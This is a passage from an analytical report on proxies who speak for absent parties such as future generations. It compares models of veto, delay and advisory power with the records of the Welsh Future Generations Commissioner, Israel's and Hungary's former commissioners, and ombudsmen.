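| A delay reveals nothing, and the agency then takes the better of stopping and going ahead | 5.9 | 7.2 |

A delay that reveals nothing leaves the agency worse off, since it faces the same choice afterwards and has lost 1 for each objection. But a delay can be worthwhile without being certain to reveal the truth. With a loss of 50, it needs better than about a one-in-seven chance of doing so, and with a loss of 15, rather more than one in five. A pause might well meet that threshold if the agency uses it to test the system on old cases, but not if the file sits untouched for six months.

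The figures assume that the agency cares about the harm. An agency that suffers none of it may learn that a system is harmful, wait out the delay and deploy it anyway. With such an agency, a delaying veto needs support, such as publicity or a court, and a final veto may be better even though it blocks many good systems.

They also assume that the proxy objects only when it suspects harm. If people blame the proxy for every harmful system it lets through but never for the useful ones it stops, it will be tempted to object to everything. Its objections would then no longer help the agency tell harmful systems from useful ones. The probability of harm after an objection would fall back to 10 per cent, and the agency would be right to ignore the objections. Requiring the proxy to publish its reasons would probably help, since somebody could then check its record.

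### A right to refuse or a right to compensation

Thousands of people may hold a consent right at once. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) compared two ways the law can protect what someone is entitled to. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder can refuse. Under a liability rule, an outsider may take or damage it without permission by paying an amount that a court or other public body sets.

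The main example is a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values a parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay $100 each to turn it into a park. The park is worth $10 million to them and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, so a price in between would suit everyone. But each owner has a reason to hold out for a larger share of the $2 million difference. If enough of them do, the total asking price exceeds $10 million and there is no park. Compulsory purchase at a fixed price solves this problem, but an owner who really values a parcel at $12,000, perhaps out of attachment to it, gets less than it is worth to them, and nobody can easily distinguish that owner from one who is bluffing.

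Families in the screening case would face the same choice. If the county needed every family's permission to use its records, a few refusals could block a system that nearly all of them would accept on fair terms. If families had only a right to compensation, the county could go ahead and pay for wrongful investigations afterwards. Compensation would suit a family that lost two days' wages, but it would be a poor remedy for a child whom investigators wrongly placed in care, because no court could put a convincing price on that harm. Giving one proxy the right to refuse on everyone's behalf stops individual families from holding out, but the proxy can still hold out, and a family that disagrees with the proxy loses its own right to refuse.

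Neither rule works for the unborn. They cannot bargain, because they do not exist when the developer needs an answer. Calabresi and Melamed noted a milder version of this problem with road accidents. A driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone the car might hit, so the law lets people drive and makes them pay for injuries afterwards. Paying afterwards works because the victim already exists and can collect the money. Nobody can pay a person who has not been born, and by the time that person could sue, the company may have closed. The non-identity problem also makes it hard to say how much that person has lost. The government could put money in a trust fund, but living people would control the fund and could spend it.

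A proxy could bargain for the unborn, but only over the deployment's terms, since it has no one to pay. Calabresi and Melamed's third category, inalienability, may suit the gravest harms better. It forbids a transaction even when both sides are willing. They thought this could make sense when the transaction would harm outsiders in ways that nobody could measure acceptably. Someone would still have to enforce the prohibition, but no proxy would have to negotiate a deal.

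### Formal and real authority

All of these models assume that whoever holds a power has the time and knowledge to use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, drop that assumption. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows little about the matter will usually approve the subordinate's recommendation for fear of choosing something worse.

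Suppose a superior understands 20 per cent of the files and the staff independently understand 90 per cent. The superior's choice prevails in the 20 per cent. In another 72 per cent, only the staff understand the file, and their preference prevails. In the remaining 8 per cent, nobody understands the file well enough to recommend anything. Giving the superior more time to read the files would change these numbers, but strengthening the superior's legal position would not. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that give subordinates control, and they mention company directors who see the annual report so late that they can only approve it.

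An advocate with a veto, three staff and a ten-day deadline has formal authority but little real authority. An advocate who can only advise may have a good deal of real authority if the agency's director is busy and trusts the advocate's reading of the evidence. A superior will rubber-stamp proposals only if it expects the average one to be better than nothing. A proxy that expects the average proposal to be harmful would refuse any it had not had time to read.

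Aghion and Tirole also found that formal authority can discourage subordinates from sharing information. Subordinates whose aims differ sharply from their superior's have a reason to keep the superior ignorant, because an informed superior will overrule them. An agency might therefore talk openly to an adviser but say as little as possible to an advocate who can block it. But people work harder to inform themselves when nobody can overrule them, so an advocate with real power has more reason to investigate. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the law requires the agency to hand over its files.

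The models lead to different expectations about what happened where governments tried these powers.

| Model | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Advice mostly changes decisions when the two sides want similar things or the proxy brings evidence that others can check | Decision-makers regularly follow uncheckable advice from proxies whose aims they oppose |
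| Agenda setter | Refusals are rare, and proposals become milder once a proxy has a veto | Developers keep submitting plans that they know the proxy will reject |
| Error costs | Delays improve decisions when someone uses the time to find out more | Pauses without any inquiry improve decisions just as much |
| Property and liability rules | Projects stall when many people can each refuse, and go ahead with quarrels over money when they can only claim compensation | Large groups with individual rights to refuse agree quickly on fair terms |
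| Formal and real authority | Staff, time and access to files predict influence better than legal powers do | Proxies with strong powers and no staff change as much as well-staffed ones |

A veto that nobody has used, as with some strong legal protections for nature, fits two of these models equally well. The developer may have trimmed every proposal to what the proxy would accept, or the proxy may have approved everything because it had no time to read the proposals. There are no refusals in either case, but comparing the developer's early drafts with the plans it submitted might show which explanation is right, particularly if the drafts date from before the proxy got its veto.

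## Advice that must be answered, as in Wales

Most offices that speak for future generations can advise the government but can't veto its decisions. The government is free to reject the advice, though in a few countries it must reply. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, which provides ten years of evidence on how much difference the duty to reply makes.

### How few offices can insist on a reply

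To find out what powers such offices have, Rose searched the 84 countries and territories that Freedom House rated "free" in 2022. Rose relied on documents in English, French or German, so the search may have missed some offices. It covered only national bodies, except in Wales, which was included because its commissioner was so unusual. Rose found 25 offices in 17 countries, and 16 of those offices still existed. Most were in Europe. As far as Rose could tell, the United States, Australia, Italy, Spain and Poland had never had one at national level.

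Rose sorted them by who serves on them.

| Type of office | Who serves on it | Found | Still existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guardian | Experts, lawyers or former politicians, usually barred from holding another political post | 9 | 4 |
| Internal advisory or coordinating body | Members of parliament or officials, alongside their ordinary jobs | 6 | 4 |
| Stakeholder council | Representatives of business, unions, environmental groups and other interests | 10 | 8 |

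Nearly all of the 25 offices could advise and publicise their views, but only four had any hard-power instrument. Every office could try to put subjects on the agenda, and most had some role while policy was being carried out. Fewer than half took part in drafting policy, and only Israel's commissioner had access to the stage at which politicians adopt it. Fifteen had no basis in a constitution or an act of parliament, which makes an office easier to weaken or close.

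By 2022 the offices had lasted just under 16 years on average, with 19 years for those still open and nine for those that had closed. The two with the most formal powers, in Israel and Hungary, had both closed, as had the four with the fewest. Rose suggests that politicians come to see a strong office as a rival and a weak one as superfluous. This is plausible, but two cases are weak evidence for the claim about strong offices. Closure also doesn't always mean failure. One weak Welsh office was a temporary measure until the present, stronger commissioner replaced it.

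Belgium has a particularly clear duty to answer. Under a 1997 law, the government must state its reasons if it decides not to follow a recommendation from the Federal Council for Sustainable Development. The council gives votes to employers, unions, environmental and development groups and youth organisations, and makes recommendations on request or on its own initiative. It made 15 in 2022, on subjects including pesticides and an index of how easily products can be repaired. Luxembourg has a similar council without the duty, so comparing how the two governments treat their councils might show what difference the duty makes, though Rose does not attempt this.

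### What the Welsh Commissioner can do

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies, including councils, health boards and the Welsh Government, to work towards seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales. They must also meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. Private companies have no duties under the Act, although some have adopted its language.

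Day to day, the Commissioner advises public bodies, does research and encourages them to think further ahead. Public bodies do not have to involve the Commissioner when they draft their objectives, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a Welsh Parliament committee's review of the Act. Derek Walker, the current Commissioner, has asked for a rule that would at least require them to send him their objectives, plans and annual reports. The Commissioner also reports on the country's progress in each parliamentary term, and the 2025 report made 50 recommendations.

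The strongest power is the review under section 20 of the Act, which is a kind of investigation. It runs in three steps:

1. The Commissioner picks one or more public bodies, which must take part and supply evidence.
2. The Commissioner makes recommendations to them.
3. Each body must publish a response.

Section 22 requires a body to take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation, unless it is satisfied that it has a good reason not to or it decides on another course. This is close to a full duty to answer, but a body that dislikes a recommendation can usually find what it considers a good reason. Walker told the committee that the review is "not a strong power, but it is the strongest power that I have". If the invented county gave its children's advocate the same power, the agency would have to hand over evidence about the screening system and explain itself in public, but it could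 still deploy the system unchanged.

Once a body has responded, the Commissioner can take no further legal action. Sophie Howe, the first Commissioner, asked the committee for a formal right to follow up reviews and a right to go to court when a body fails to comply with one.

By March 2026 Commissioners had used section 20 only twice, both times under Howe. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee it was unclear whether the reviews had changed anything. Howe said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to produce action. If so, the number of reviews understates the power's effect, much as the number of refusals understates the effect of a veto. But Howe is an interested witness, and others have little evidence to examine when a threat works.

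Money is one reason for the small number. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the office gets £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, which is about 5p for every £1,000. Reviews cost extra. The office used to save for them, but Walker said a change in accounting rules now prevents it from holding reserves. The Welsh Government funds the office and appoints the Commissioner, so it has a good deal of control over whether the Commissioner can afford to review it. The committee called the funding problem "unacceptable".

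The office has since added a third review, Project Ynni (Welsh for "energy"), which appears in Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026). It is the first section 20 review since Howe left.

### What the government's answers are worth

The Welsh Government's replies to two reports on the Act in 2025 give some idea of how it answers advice. One report was by Walker and the other by the Auditor General for Wales, who examines how public bodies apply the Act. The Senedd committee printed the replies to nine recommendations that it supported, five of them Walker's. The government accepted none of the nine outright. It accepted six "in principle", rejected two and said it was considering the other "positively for the future".

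Nine recommendations chosen by a committee cannot show what share of Walker's 50 the government accepted, and none of the nine came from a section 20 review. But the replies show that acceptance in principle can fall short of a commitment to act. The Auditor General asked for a timetable for evaluating the Act. The government accepted this in principle but said it would not decide on any evaluation until after the May 2026 election. Walker asked for earlier budgets and funding settlements that cover several years. The government accepted this in principle too, but listed reasons it might be unable to deliver them. Counting these replies as successes would overstate the Commissioner's influence, and compliance rates for ombudsmen should be read with the same care.

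The rejections were more useful. Walker wanted the government to ring-fence money for preventing problems. The government refused because local authorities had repeatedly asked for money without such conditions, and because it thought preventive spending was hard to separate fairly from other spending. An outsider can check both arguments. The Auditor General had asked for other ways of encouraging prevention, such as learning from work outside Wales, but the government's reply largely repeated its case against ring-fencing. The committee told the next government to reconsider the rejection.

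A duty to answer seems to work best when somebody reads the answers. A parliamentary committee read these nearly a year after the two reports came out, shortly before an election. An adviser commenting on a contract that the agency will sign next month could not wait that long.

### Who stopped the M4 relief road

The best-known claim for the Commissioner's influence concerns the M4 relief road south of Newport, which the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, decided not to build in June 2019. Howe had opposed the road as incompatible with the Act, while the inspector who ran the public inquiry had recommended building it. Admirers of the Act have since called the decision a win for future generations, and the office's own history, Future Generations Wales' *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*, lists transport among the policies it has influenced.

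Drakeford gave two reasons for refusing the road. The cabinet was not willing to give up the other projects that the same money could pay for, and the road would damage the Gwent Levels, a historic wetland landscape on its route. He gave that damage more weight than the inspector had, and said he would have refused the road on environmental grounds even if the money had been available.

Either reason was enough to end the project. The financial reason has no obvious connection with the Commissioner, since any government short of money might have reached the same conclusion. The environmental reason is closer to Howe's argument, but conservation groups had made the same case about the Levels for years. The Act didn't settle the question either, because the Welsh Government had told the inquiry that the road was consistent with the Act.

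So Howe did not stop the road, and had no power to. Howe's advice may have made it easier for Drakeford to refuse, by giving him a principle to justify an unpopular decision. This would fit the cheap-talk model, in which advice has most effect when the adviser and the decision-maker already want similar things. But the refusal is also consistent with Howe having had no influence. Several witnesses, including Howe, told the Senedd committee that it is hard to show that a decision resulted from the Act and not from something else.

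### Whether the office needs more teeth

The committee heard repeated complaints that the Act "lacks teeth". The Deputy Commissioner, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, described three kinds of commissioner in Wales. A regulator, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, can set legal standards and enforce them. A champion, such as the Children's Commissioner, supports a group whose rights are usually backed by a declaration. The Future Generations Commissioner is a promoter, which is more like a coach. Walker called this the weakest kind.

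Several witnesses pointed out that nobody has yet successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision in court, and Food Sense Wales, which works on food policy, cited failed attempts to use it against new fast-food outlets. Caer Smyth, a legal academic at Cardiff University, thought some duties in the Act could support a case, such as the duty to take account of its five ways of working. But these duties are about procedure, so if a court found that a council had failed to consider the long term, the council could then consider it and approve the same outlet. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, said the government had deliberately not given people rights they could enforce against public bodies.

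Defenders of the present arrangement have argued that enforcement would encourage officials to comply on paper and discourage them from working with the Commissioner. They included the Vale of Glamorgan Council, Natural Resources Wales and a director of Public Health Wales. The Act binds all three bodies, so they had a reason to prefer a Commissioner who advises to one who enforces. But their interests don't fully explain the disagreement, since Denbighshire council and the association that represents Welsh councils both criticised the lack of enforcement, while Howe and the Auditor General supported the emphasis on changing officials' habits. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates share less with a superior who can overrule them, which gives the defenders some further support.

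Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied offices of this kind for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy. Their report, *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, draws on desk research and interviews with seven experts. They find that most such offices have little binding authority and depend on advocacy, reporting and bringing people together. Even so, they think the offices can shape public debate, improve coordination within government and strengthen accountability. They recommend building support gradually, with legal protection for the office's independence and strong networks in politics, the media and civil society.

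The evidence that habits have changed in Wales is mixed. The National Infrastructure Commission for Wales told the Senedd committee that the Act had contributed to a "culture shift", with new teams and more attention to the long term. The Auditor General agreed that the Act was changing conversations and some everyday decisions. But he found public bodies that had given it little or no explicit thought, and concluded that it was not producing the intended system-wide change. His view probably deserves more weight than the others, because his job is to examine public bodies and he has no stake in the Act's reputation.

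Peter Davies, an earlier sustainable development commissioner, said that a body can obey the Act without changing by meeting the requirements through a separate process and planning its actual work as before. The committee also consulted nearly 350 members of the public. Few knew much about the Act, and many felt that public bodies ignored their views in consultations. Walker, too, was "frustrated at progress", according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

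The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Jenny Rathbone, called on the next government to give the Act "real teeth" when the committee published its findings in March 2026. The committee's recommendations were milder. It found opinion on enforcement fairly evenly split and worried that too much power would damage the Commissioner's relationship with public bodies. Academic witnesses had reminded it that Israel's much stronger commissioner lasted one term. It therefore did not adopt a proposal to let the Commissioner issue directives. It asked the next government to consider a right to bring legal challenges, and to consider moving the Commissioner's appointment and funding to the Senedd by early 2029.

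Secure funding for the Commissioner could matter more than a right to sue. Most of the duties that a court can enforce are procedural, so a right to sue would be of limited use unless the government also tightened those duties. Secure funding would let the Commissioner use the section 20 power more than once every few years, including against the Welsh Government.

### The call to pause AI data centres

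In November 2026 Walker used the office's advisory power on a large technology decision. Data centres house the computers that run AI systems, and the UK Government has designated AI Growth Zones in North and South Wales to attract them. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* reports that the UK Government expects £10 billion of investment in the southern zone. The government also expects the zones to support around 3,400 jobs in the north and at least 5,000 in the south. Those figures include both temporary and permanent jobs, and a finished data centre needs few staff for its size. A Scottish countryside charity has questioned how the government estimated the jobs.

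Walker called for a pause on approvals of new AI data centres until Wales has national guidance and safeguards. Price (2026) reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that Walker also wanted decisions to be consistent with the 2015 Act. The Welsh countryside charity CPRW backed the call within two weeks. Shipton (2026), in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, describes the pause the charity supported as covering all new data centres until their collective environmental impact can be fully assessed.

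Collective impact is the strongest part of the case. A council that receives one application can estimate how much power and water that building will use, but it has little reason to add up the demands of every other data centre proposed in Wales. Each approval could be reasonable by itself while the total exceeded what the grid or the rivers could support, and people not yet born would live with the result. A national assessment could identify this problem, which would make the delay useful. But the guidance could take years to arrive. A pause with no end date would then work as a ban, and Wales would lose whatever jobs and investment the centres would have brought.

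Walker cannot impose the pause. The Welsh Government did not have to answer the call unless it formed part of a section 20 review. Developers can ignore it because the Act does not bind them, and councils may keep approving applications.

Ministers can delay a data centre, and they had done so before Walker spoke. In September they issued a holding direction, an order that stops a council from granting permission while ministers consider whether to take over the decision. It concerned a plan to replace a hospital park-and-ride site in Cardiff, according to Molloy (2026), in *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*. In November ministers "called in" an application for a data centre in the east of the city, apparently the same scheme, which means that they will decide it themselves. Shipton (2026), in *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*, reports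 that they did this less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet. Opponents celebrated, although ministers could still approve the application.

Friends of the Earth had also called for a Welsh moratorium before Walker did, and was collecting signatures by late October. Its petition, *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales*, asks for a plan that explains why the country needs data centres and how many it can support while meeting its climate and nature targets. Walker's call therefore added official support to an existing campaign. If ministers agree to a pause, it will be as hard to tell how much credit the Commissioner deserves as it was with the M4.

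On 4 December, supporters of the pause were still asking for it. Walker could press the matter by opening a section 20 review of how the Welsh Government handles data centres, which would oblige ministers to supply evidence and publish a response. But the office may not have the time and money for a review, and section 20 would not stop councils from approving more data centres while the review was under way.

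## Power to delay or to sue, as in Israel and Hungary

The Welsh Commissioner can call for a pause but can't impose one. Earlier offices for future generations in Israel and Hungary had more power. The Israeli office could delay a bill in parliament, and the Hungarian office could take polluters and public authorities to court. Neither office lasted long. The Israeli commissioner served a single five-year term, and the Hungarian office closed less than four years after it opened.

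### How a right to prepare an opinion became a power to delay

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its Commissioner for Future Generations in March 2001. Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's law committee, took the post. Its remit covered twelve fields, including technology, health and the economy. The English text of the law, in the Knesset's *Commission For Future Generations* (2016), sets out the procedure:

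1. The Knesset's staff sent the Commissioner every bill.
2. The Commissioner picked out those that could have significant consequences for future generations.
3. The committee handling such a bill had to invite the Commissioner and agree a date for the debate, allowing "reasonable time" to collect data and prepare an opinion.
4. A summary of the opinion went to the full Knesset with the bill.

The third step gave the Commissioner a delaying veto, or something close to one, because the law put no upper limit on "reasonable time". In the translation, the time is "at his discretion", and "his" could refer to the committee chair or the Commissioner. If the chair decided, the Commissioner had little power to delay.

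Shoham interpreted this power broadly. According to *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (Krajnyák, 2023), the office claimed the right to give an informed opinion even when the law required the Knesset to decide by a certain date. A delay of a few weeks can defeat a bill with a deadline, so a committee in a hurry had a reason to bargain. The Commission's flow chart allowed for this. If a committee agreed changes with the Commissioner in advance, he did not have to submit an opinion, and the vote could take place sooner.

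Krajnyák calls this an informal veto. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, an online profile of the office, attributes the same description to the World Future Council, which campaigns for such offices. The term probably overstates the power. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes Shoham saying that a commissioner who delayed a bill risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". He rarely used the power, and then only behind the scenes.

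It is therefore hard to name a bill that the Commissioner held up, but Shoham did claim to have influenced several. In October 2006 he told the Knesset's House Committee that, after a "very big" battle over 45 billion shekels, the office had made sure that Israel Railways' assets would go towards developing the railway (Knesset, *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת*, 2006). On pensions, he sat on the steering committee for a compulsory pension law, and later said that the office had started the move in the Knesset to raise the retirement age. He was defending the office against abolition both times, so he had a reason to exaggerate. On the railway, though, he appealed to the memory of the member who had proposed the abolition, who was in the room.

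He did not say that delay had decided either matter. The office could also demand documents from ministries, local councils and state companies, though a minister could withhold them on grounds such as national security. Shoham thought this power had a lot of influence on environmental questions. In five years the office took up 273 issues, 93 of them bills. If Shoham used the power to delay as rarely as he said, he could not have seriously delayed most of those bills.

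### How the Knesset emptied the post

Shoham's term ended in 2006, soon after an election, and the Knesset did not appoint a successor. That October Avigdor Yitzhaki, who chaired the governing coalition, asked the House Committee to fast-track a bill abolishing the post. He said the office would cost 5 million shekels in the next year's budget and that he had made little use of its work. Shoham put the cost at 2.3 million shekels for six positions. Yitzhaki argued for acting while the post was vacant, because a new commissioner would have a fixed term. He wanted a more efficient office to replace it quickly.

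Four years later the post was still in the law and still vacant. This may be why accounts differ on when the office ended. Most give 2006, but Krajnyák says the Knesset abolished it in 2007. The House Committee was debating another abolition bill in November 2010, as its minutes show (the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010)). Moshe Gafni, one of the bill's sponsors, complained that the Knesset was breaking its own law by leaving the post empty, and proposed repealing the law to end the violation.

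Shoham offered to give up the delay clause, which had drawn complaints. This did not satisfy Yariv Levin, the bill's other sponsor and the committee's chair, because he objected mainly to the advice. Levin was happy to receive data about the future from the Knesset's research centre, but he did not want a prominent official telling the public what future generations needed, since an elected member who disagreed would start the argument at a disadvantage. He said he could debate another member as an equal, but not "the oracle of Delphi". Gafni added that members already had to reckon with legal advisers, the State Comptroller and the High Court. The commissioner's defenders replied that members were free to decide against his advice, and one noted that they had done so before.

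Shoham said the attempt to close the office began when the government, the prime minister and the Speaker changed. He also blamed people whose interests had suffered from the office's positions. The change of government explains the timing well, but not why support for abolition lasted. Yitzhaki's party, Kadima, led the government in 2006 and was in opposition by 2010, but it still backed the bill. Its spokeswoman in the committee, Rachel Adatto, said the environment ministry and the Knesset's environmental members had become strong enough to make another overseer unnecessary.

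Some Knesset members later regretted the loss, and five of them signed a bill, *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021* (2021), to set up a new commission.

### Hungary's power to go to court

Hungary's parliament created the office of Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations in December 2007, with almost no opposition. The environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp took office the following year. In *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, Tóth Ambrusné (2010) gives a detailed account of the office's first two years, though she worked there as a legal adviser.

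Anyone could complain to the office, which could enter premises and read documents without a court's permission. Fülöp could then make a recommendation, which the recipient had to answer but not follow. He also had several ways of taking a dispute further:

- He could tell any person or company to stop harming the environment and, if the reply was unsatisfactory, ask a court to halt the activity.
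- He could seek the suspension of an official decision, such as a building permit, if it looked illegal and threatened irreversible damage.
- He could appeal against environmental decisions, ask a court to review them, or join a case that someone else had brought.
- He could ask the Constitutional Court to review a law.

In Israel the Commissioner could cause a delay just by saying that he was not ready. The Commissioner in Hungary had to persuade a judge that something was unlawful, which is harder, but the judge could then stop a project permanently.

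Tóth Ambrusné's examples do not show that the threat of going to court made much difference. In one, the council of Budapest's District XV planned to allow denser building beside a busy motorway, where noise and air pollution already exceeded the legal limits. Fülöp said in a statement that the plan was incompatible with sustainable development. The council dropped the plan and ordered an assessment of its impact. It may have worried that Fülöp would go to court, or it may have found the argument convincing.

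In the other case, officials had authorised a power plant at Szerencs, in the buffer zone of a World Heritage wine region. Fülöp found that nobody had assessed how the plant, and the energy grass grown to fuel it, would affect the site. The supervising authority rejected his recommendations, and a court sided with the authority. However, the investigation did lead the culture ministry to accept his advice to prepare a law on World Heritage sites and to involve him in drafting it.

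Fülöp achieved both results through advice. Krajnyák writes that the office seldom used its right to sue polluters, partly because doing so looked like taking over the environmental authorities' job. The office was also short of time. It had 35 staff, 19 of them lawyers, but by the end of 2009 it had received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and finished only 97.

### What the Hungarian deputy can still do

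The party Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to write a new constitution. In January 2012 a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced the separate ombudsmen. The commissioner had one deputy for future generations and another for national minorities. The official explanation of the new constitution gives no reason for the change. Legal scholars sympathetic to it argued that several independent ombudsmen would interpret the law differently and come into conflict.

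Fülöp objected that environmental cases needed a specialist office and asked the Constitutional Court to review the merger. But the new Commissioner, his legal successor, did not want to continue the case, so the court rejected it. The right to sue therefore gave no protection once the government could decide who held it.

| Power | Ombudsman, 2008–2011 | Deputy, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | Yes, with or without a complaint | May propose one to the Commissioner and take part in it |
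| Ask the Constitutional Court to review a law | Yes | May propose this to the Commissioner |
| Order a polluter to stop, and sue if it refuses | Yes | No |
| Propose new laws | Yes | Yes |
| Warn the public | Yes | Yes |

The deputy can still influence cases that others bring. In 2017 the Constitutional Court relied on a brief from the Commissioner and the deputy when it ruled that selling protected natural areas without a legal guarantee of their preservation was unconstitutional. In 2018 the President of the Republic cited the deputy's arguments in a petition against a rule that would have let people drill groundwater wells without limit. The court struck the rule down.

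The new constitution helped in both cases. It obliges the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources for future generations. The old constitution never mentioned future generations, and Fülöp had pressed for such wording. The office is weaker than it was, but it can now cite this duty. The deputy's successes depended on the support of a president or a Commissioner, though. Without it, a deputy could do little more than warn the public and propose new laws.

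### Whether strong powers provoke abolition

The main evidence that strong powers provoke abolition is that these two offices, the most powerful in Rose's survey, both closed. But seven of the other 23 also closed, and if the nine closures had been random, there would have been about a 12 per cent chance that both of these offices were among them.

Offices with little power also closed. The UK's Sustainable Development Commission could advise ministers and monitor their progress but could not block anything, and it shut in 2011 after the government withdrew its funding. France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations, set up in 1993, was purely advisory. Its chair, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, resigned in 1995 to protest France's resumption of nuclear tests, and the council stopped working.

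Ratings of the offices don't settle the matter either. *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations*, a student thesis (Kopča, 2024), reports how the researcher von Knebel scored nine institutions out of 5. Wales scored highest, with 4.1. Israel's commission got 1.5, and only New Zealand's Commission for the Future, which lasted from 1977 to 1982, scored lower. But longevity was one of von Knebel's seven criteria, so an office that closed early would score lower for that reason alone.

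The politicians' statements at the time are better evidence. In Israel, members complained that the Commissioner interfered with their work, and delay was one of their complaints. But when Shoham offered to give up the power to delay, Levin still wanted to abolish the post. His objection to an unelected official with a public platform would apply equally to the Welsh Commissioner, who has never been able to delay a bill.

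The Hungarian reform is harder to interpret. It also ended the independence of ombudsmen with weaker powers, so the right to sue cannot be the whole explanation. But the government could have moved that right to the new office and didn't. Krajnyák's point that Fülöp rarely used the right makes it less likely that lawsuits provoked the change.

The evidence better supports the conclusion that an office is in danger if it lacks supporters in the next parliament, whatever its powers. Strong powers probably make enemies faster, but they did not stop the Knesset from leaving the post vacant, which took no vote, or Hungary's parliament from rewriting the constitution. Providing for vacancies in the law might protect such an office better than weakening its powers would. For instance, the outgoing commissioner could stay in office until a successor arrives.

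### Giving the delay to elected members

Levin complained that nobody had elected the person causing the trouble. In *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, González-Ricoy distinguishes devices that move authority to independent bodies from devices that bind elected officials to rules. A rule that lets elected members cause the delay would avoid Levin's complaint.

In 2009, the Norwegian philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposed a submajority rule, which lets a minority of a set size trigger a procedure that the majority must follow. In his version, one-third of the legislature could postpone the final vote on a bill until after the next election, or force a referendum, if it believed that the bill might seriously harm future generations. If the invented county had such a rule, three members of a nine-member board could keep the screening system switched off until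 voters had chosen a new board.

Either way, living people would still decide. The rule would help the unborn only if voters cared more about them than legislators did, or if facts that emerged during the delay changed people's minds. The length of the delay would also be arbitrary. In a four-year term, a bill that reached its final vote in the first month could wait nearly four years, while one that reached it in the last month would hardly wait at all.

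The usual objection is that minorities would abuse the rule. Almost every law affects the future, so members who simply disliked a carbon tax could delay it for years by saying that it would leave their descendants poorer. The rule would then protect the status quo, which may be what is harming future people.

A one-third threshold keeps out small parties, but the main opposition party can often reach it alone. The rule could also require the minority to publish its reasons, which would expose weak reasons to ridicule but not stop the minority from acting on them. A court could reject bad reasons, but the rule was meant to avoid giving an unelected body that role. Exempting budgets and emergencies is simpler and would stop a minority from paralysing the government.

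Denmark has had a similar rule since 1953, though it is not limited to future generations. One-third of its parliament can send a newly passed bill to a referendum, with exceptions that include tax and finance bills. Members have used this power only once, in 1963, when voters rejected four laws on land. Such rare use offers some reassurance about abuse, but a minority that forces a referendum may lose it in public. Postponing a bill until the next election is less risky for the minority, so members might well use that power more often.

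## Ombudsmen with and without binding powers

Hungary's commissioner for future generations was an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about how public bodies, and sometimes companies, have treated people. Ombudsmen for future generations are very rare, but many countries have ombudsmen who serve living people, and some publish how often public bodies follow their advice. Most ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy, but a few can order one, so researchers can compare advisory and binding powers across far more cases than the offices for future generations ever handled.

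### From complaint to recommendation

EU law requires large online platforms to assess the risks their services create. A journalist asked the European Commission for the assessment by the social media platform X. The Commission refused, presuming that disclosure could harm X's commercial interests and an ongoing investigation of the company.

The journalist then complained to the European Ombudsman, who oversees the EU's institutions and can take up a complaint only if the complainant has already tried to settle the matter with the institution. The office opened an inquiry in September 2024. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration, a failure of good administration such as delay, carelessness or misleading information, according to the office's *Annual Report 2025*. The Commission had relied on a general presumption without examining the document. Anjinho recommended that it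 examine the document and release as much of it as possible. The Commission did not follow the recommendation, and in May 2026 she closed the case and expressed regret, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

An ombudsman judges how an institution behaved and leaves the policy to others. In the invented county, an ombudsman could find that the agency skipped its own tests of the screening system, but not that it should have hired more caseworkers instead of using the system.

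### How far complainants resemble absent parties

People who complain to an ombudsman can speak for themselves, but they usually lack access to the institution's files and the money for a lawsuit. They may also have no legal claim, because poor administration is often lawful. An ombudsman can read the files and does not charge the complainant.

Complainants are otherwise not much like absent parties. A complainant decides whether to complain, supplies evidence and can object to the result, none of which a four-year-old or an unborn person can do. An ombudsman is also meant to be impartial, so a child whose case reached one would still need someone to argue it. Most complaints come after the harm, when it is too late to prevent a system from being switched on.

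Absent parties can benefit if others may complain on their behalf or if the ombudsman can act without a complaint. A civil society organisation argued that the bodies writing technical standards for AI did not represent interests in a balanced way, which prompted Anjinho's inquiry into how the Commission oversees those standards. Such inquiries are a small part of the office's work. In 2025 it opened 480 inquiries based on complaints and one strategic inquiry of its own. In the UK, a complaint about a government department must first go through a member of parliament. MPs questioned this requirement at a 2026 hearing, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote, a website that covers parliamentary business.

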